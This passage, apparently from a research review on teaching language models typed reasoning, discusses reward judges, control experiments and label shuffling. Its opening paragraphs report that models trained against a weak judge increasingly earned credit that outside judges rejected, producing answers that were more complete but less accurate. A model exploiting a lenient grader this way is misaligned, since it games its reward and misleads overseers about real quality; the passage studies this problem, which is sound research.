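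Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise and stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. A good judge therefore greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One common mistake was to credit a claim that the answer never stated, because the judge had inferred it from context. The models that judged LogicGraph's proofs seem to have made the same mistake with missing rules.

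Changing the judges may not be enough if they all answer the same narrow question. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, outside judges who used the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while those who rated the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. For PEARL, the equivalent of rating answers as a whole would be to show experts the paper with its graphs from before and after repair, in random order, and ask which graph better represents the paper's argument.

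Unseen tasks with definite answers can be scored without a judge. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on abductive problems. The reward was the average of three scores: whether the answer was right, how much of the evidence the reasoning addressed, and whether the reasoning went from the evidence to the explanation rather than the reverse. For a control group, the reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

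On 11 tasks not used in training, the models trained with the full reward beat the untrained models by an average of 7.4 points and the control group by 2.7. Only the 2.7-point difference should be credited to the rewards for reasoning. It is decent evidence of a real benefit, because the tasks were scored only on final answers. The benefit may not be specific to abduction, since the models also improved on every non-abductive control task that Salimi and colleagues included. Nobody has run a similar test on a model trained to produce ARCHE-style graphs.

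*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to Peirce's types by training models on artificial deductive, inductive and abductive tasks. This improved their performance on realistic problems outside the training material, most reliably for deduction. But the study used only one kind of task for each type, and it trained models to make these inferences, not to label them.

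A control without structure is also useful for testing whether structure helps. Ryu and colleagues trained models to rewrite arguments as lists of premises and a conclusion, then trained them on seven tasks such as rating arguments and answering legal questions. For comparison, they trained other models on ordinary prose analyses of arguments. With Qwen3-8B, the average score on the seven tasks was 68.8 after the structured training, 64.4 after the prose analyses and 66.4 with neither, so the structure seems to help. The lists don't label the type of each step, which makes it more plausible that LECTOR's graphs could be useful without their type labels.

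Researchers could test the labels themselves by shuffling them. In a small example from *TRACES*, classifiers learned to recognise step labels such as "verification" from the original data but learned almost nothing when the same labels were assigned at random. The labels therefore match something in the text, but this doesn't show that using them improves reasoning.

Training on shuffled or corrupted reasoning gives mixed results. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that models trained on reasoning steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as models trained on correct steps, and generalised better to unfamiliar tasks. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found the opposite on school mathematics, where clean steps helped much more as problems got longer. But a model trained with 30 per cent of the sentences shuffled still solved 75 per cent of problems at one level of difficulty,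 compared with 25 per cent for a model trained without steps. Outperforming a model trained without steps is therefore weak evidence that the content of the steps matters.

The control for LECTOR would need three versions of the training: one with the original labels, one with plain arrows, and one with types shuffled among whole steps so that every pair of premises stayed well formed. The reward would also have to check the labels, or the model could ignore them. If all three versions produced equally good introductions and did equally well on unseen problems, the types would add little beyond a format. If the version with the original labels did better, especially on longer arguments and with outside judges, that would be the first good evidence that learning Peirce's types improves a model's reasoning.
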